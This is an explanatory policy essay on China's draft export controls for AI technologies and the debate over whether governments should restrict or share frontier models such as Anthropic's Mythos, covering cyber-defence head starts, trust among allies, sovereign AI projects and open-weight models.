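On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would need permission to install a listed model in a Brazilian data centre, but not to serve Brazilian customers from China.

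The Biden administration had drawn a similar line in 2025, but Lutnick's June letter went much further. China published its draft before adopting a final list, whereas Anthropic learned of the restrictions it faced on the evening they took effect. Chinese companies still got little reprieve, because they have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

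The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemption is partly a practical matter, since nobody can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded. The draft matters more for future releases. If a company needs even a simplified licence to publish a new model's weights, the Chinese government could block the release, and countries that chose Chinese open models to avoid depending on the United States would need China's approval for the next version.

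### Restricting models or sharing them

People who favour restriction first cite the risk of misuse, since no developer can promise that its safeguards will hold. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a weaker, commercially available model to automate most of a cyber operation against about thirty targets.

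They also worry about theft. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to ask whether a rival could distil a model that anyone can query, whether someone will find a jailbreak if every paying customer has access, and whether someone will steal a model run in poorly protected data centres. Leicht calls these fair points and expects governments to find the companies' answers unsatisfactory. A foreign partner adds another place where a leak could happen. Semafor reported that American officials were concerned about one early user of Mythos with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

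The most persuasive argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time to patch. A model that finds a flaw helps whoever uses it first, and defenders need weeks to write a fix and get it installed. Trump's order set up a clearinghouse to check for vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and called for giving covered models to defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Anthropic had followed the same reasoning with Glasswing. A head start works even if it lasts only a month or two, and it may not last much longer than that.

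The argument for giving defenders a head start also applies abroad, where many defenders work. Hospitals and banks in Europe run much of the same software as those in America, so they benefit when an American company patches a common program. But nobody in the United States is likely to check the software that a Danish water company wrote for itself. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter calling on the US government to lift the June restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about a shared danger. Foreign testers can also find weaknesses that American ones miss.

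Supporters of sharing also argue that a sudden cutoff destroys trust, which is slow to rebuild. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the cutoff to the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, which alarmed people elsewhere and led European customers to look for alternatives. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's head of technology policy, called the Anthropic cutoff "another wake-up call". The cutoff also undercut the administration's programme to export complete American AI systems, since a foreign hospital has to consider whether Washington might switch its system off.

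Allies that can't rely on American models may build their own or use open ones. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded "sovereign AI" projects in 46 countries. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a national frontier model. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched a system that switches between publicly available models, and advertised it as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run.

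The June shutdown did not cause most of this. Governments had started many of the sovereign projects earlier, for reasons that included jobs and national pride, and few of them have the money or chips to match the leading American companies. Cheap Chinese models would have attracted customers anyway. But the shutdown made a theoretical risk concrete for cautious buyers abroad, who went 18 days without a product they had just begun to use.

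Open models also limit what restriction can achieve. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls then work only at particular chokepoints. The American framework excludes open-weight models, although the best ones are only months behind the closed models it covers. Officials can therefore use restrictions to give defenders a few months, but the delay helps much less if defenders abroad can't use the model during that time.
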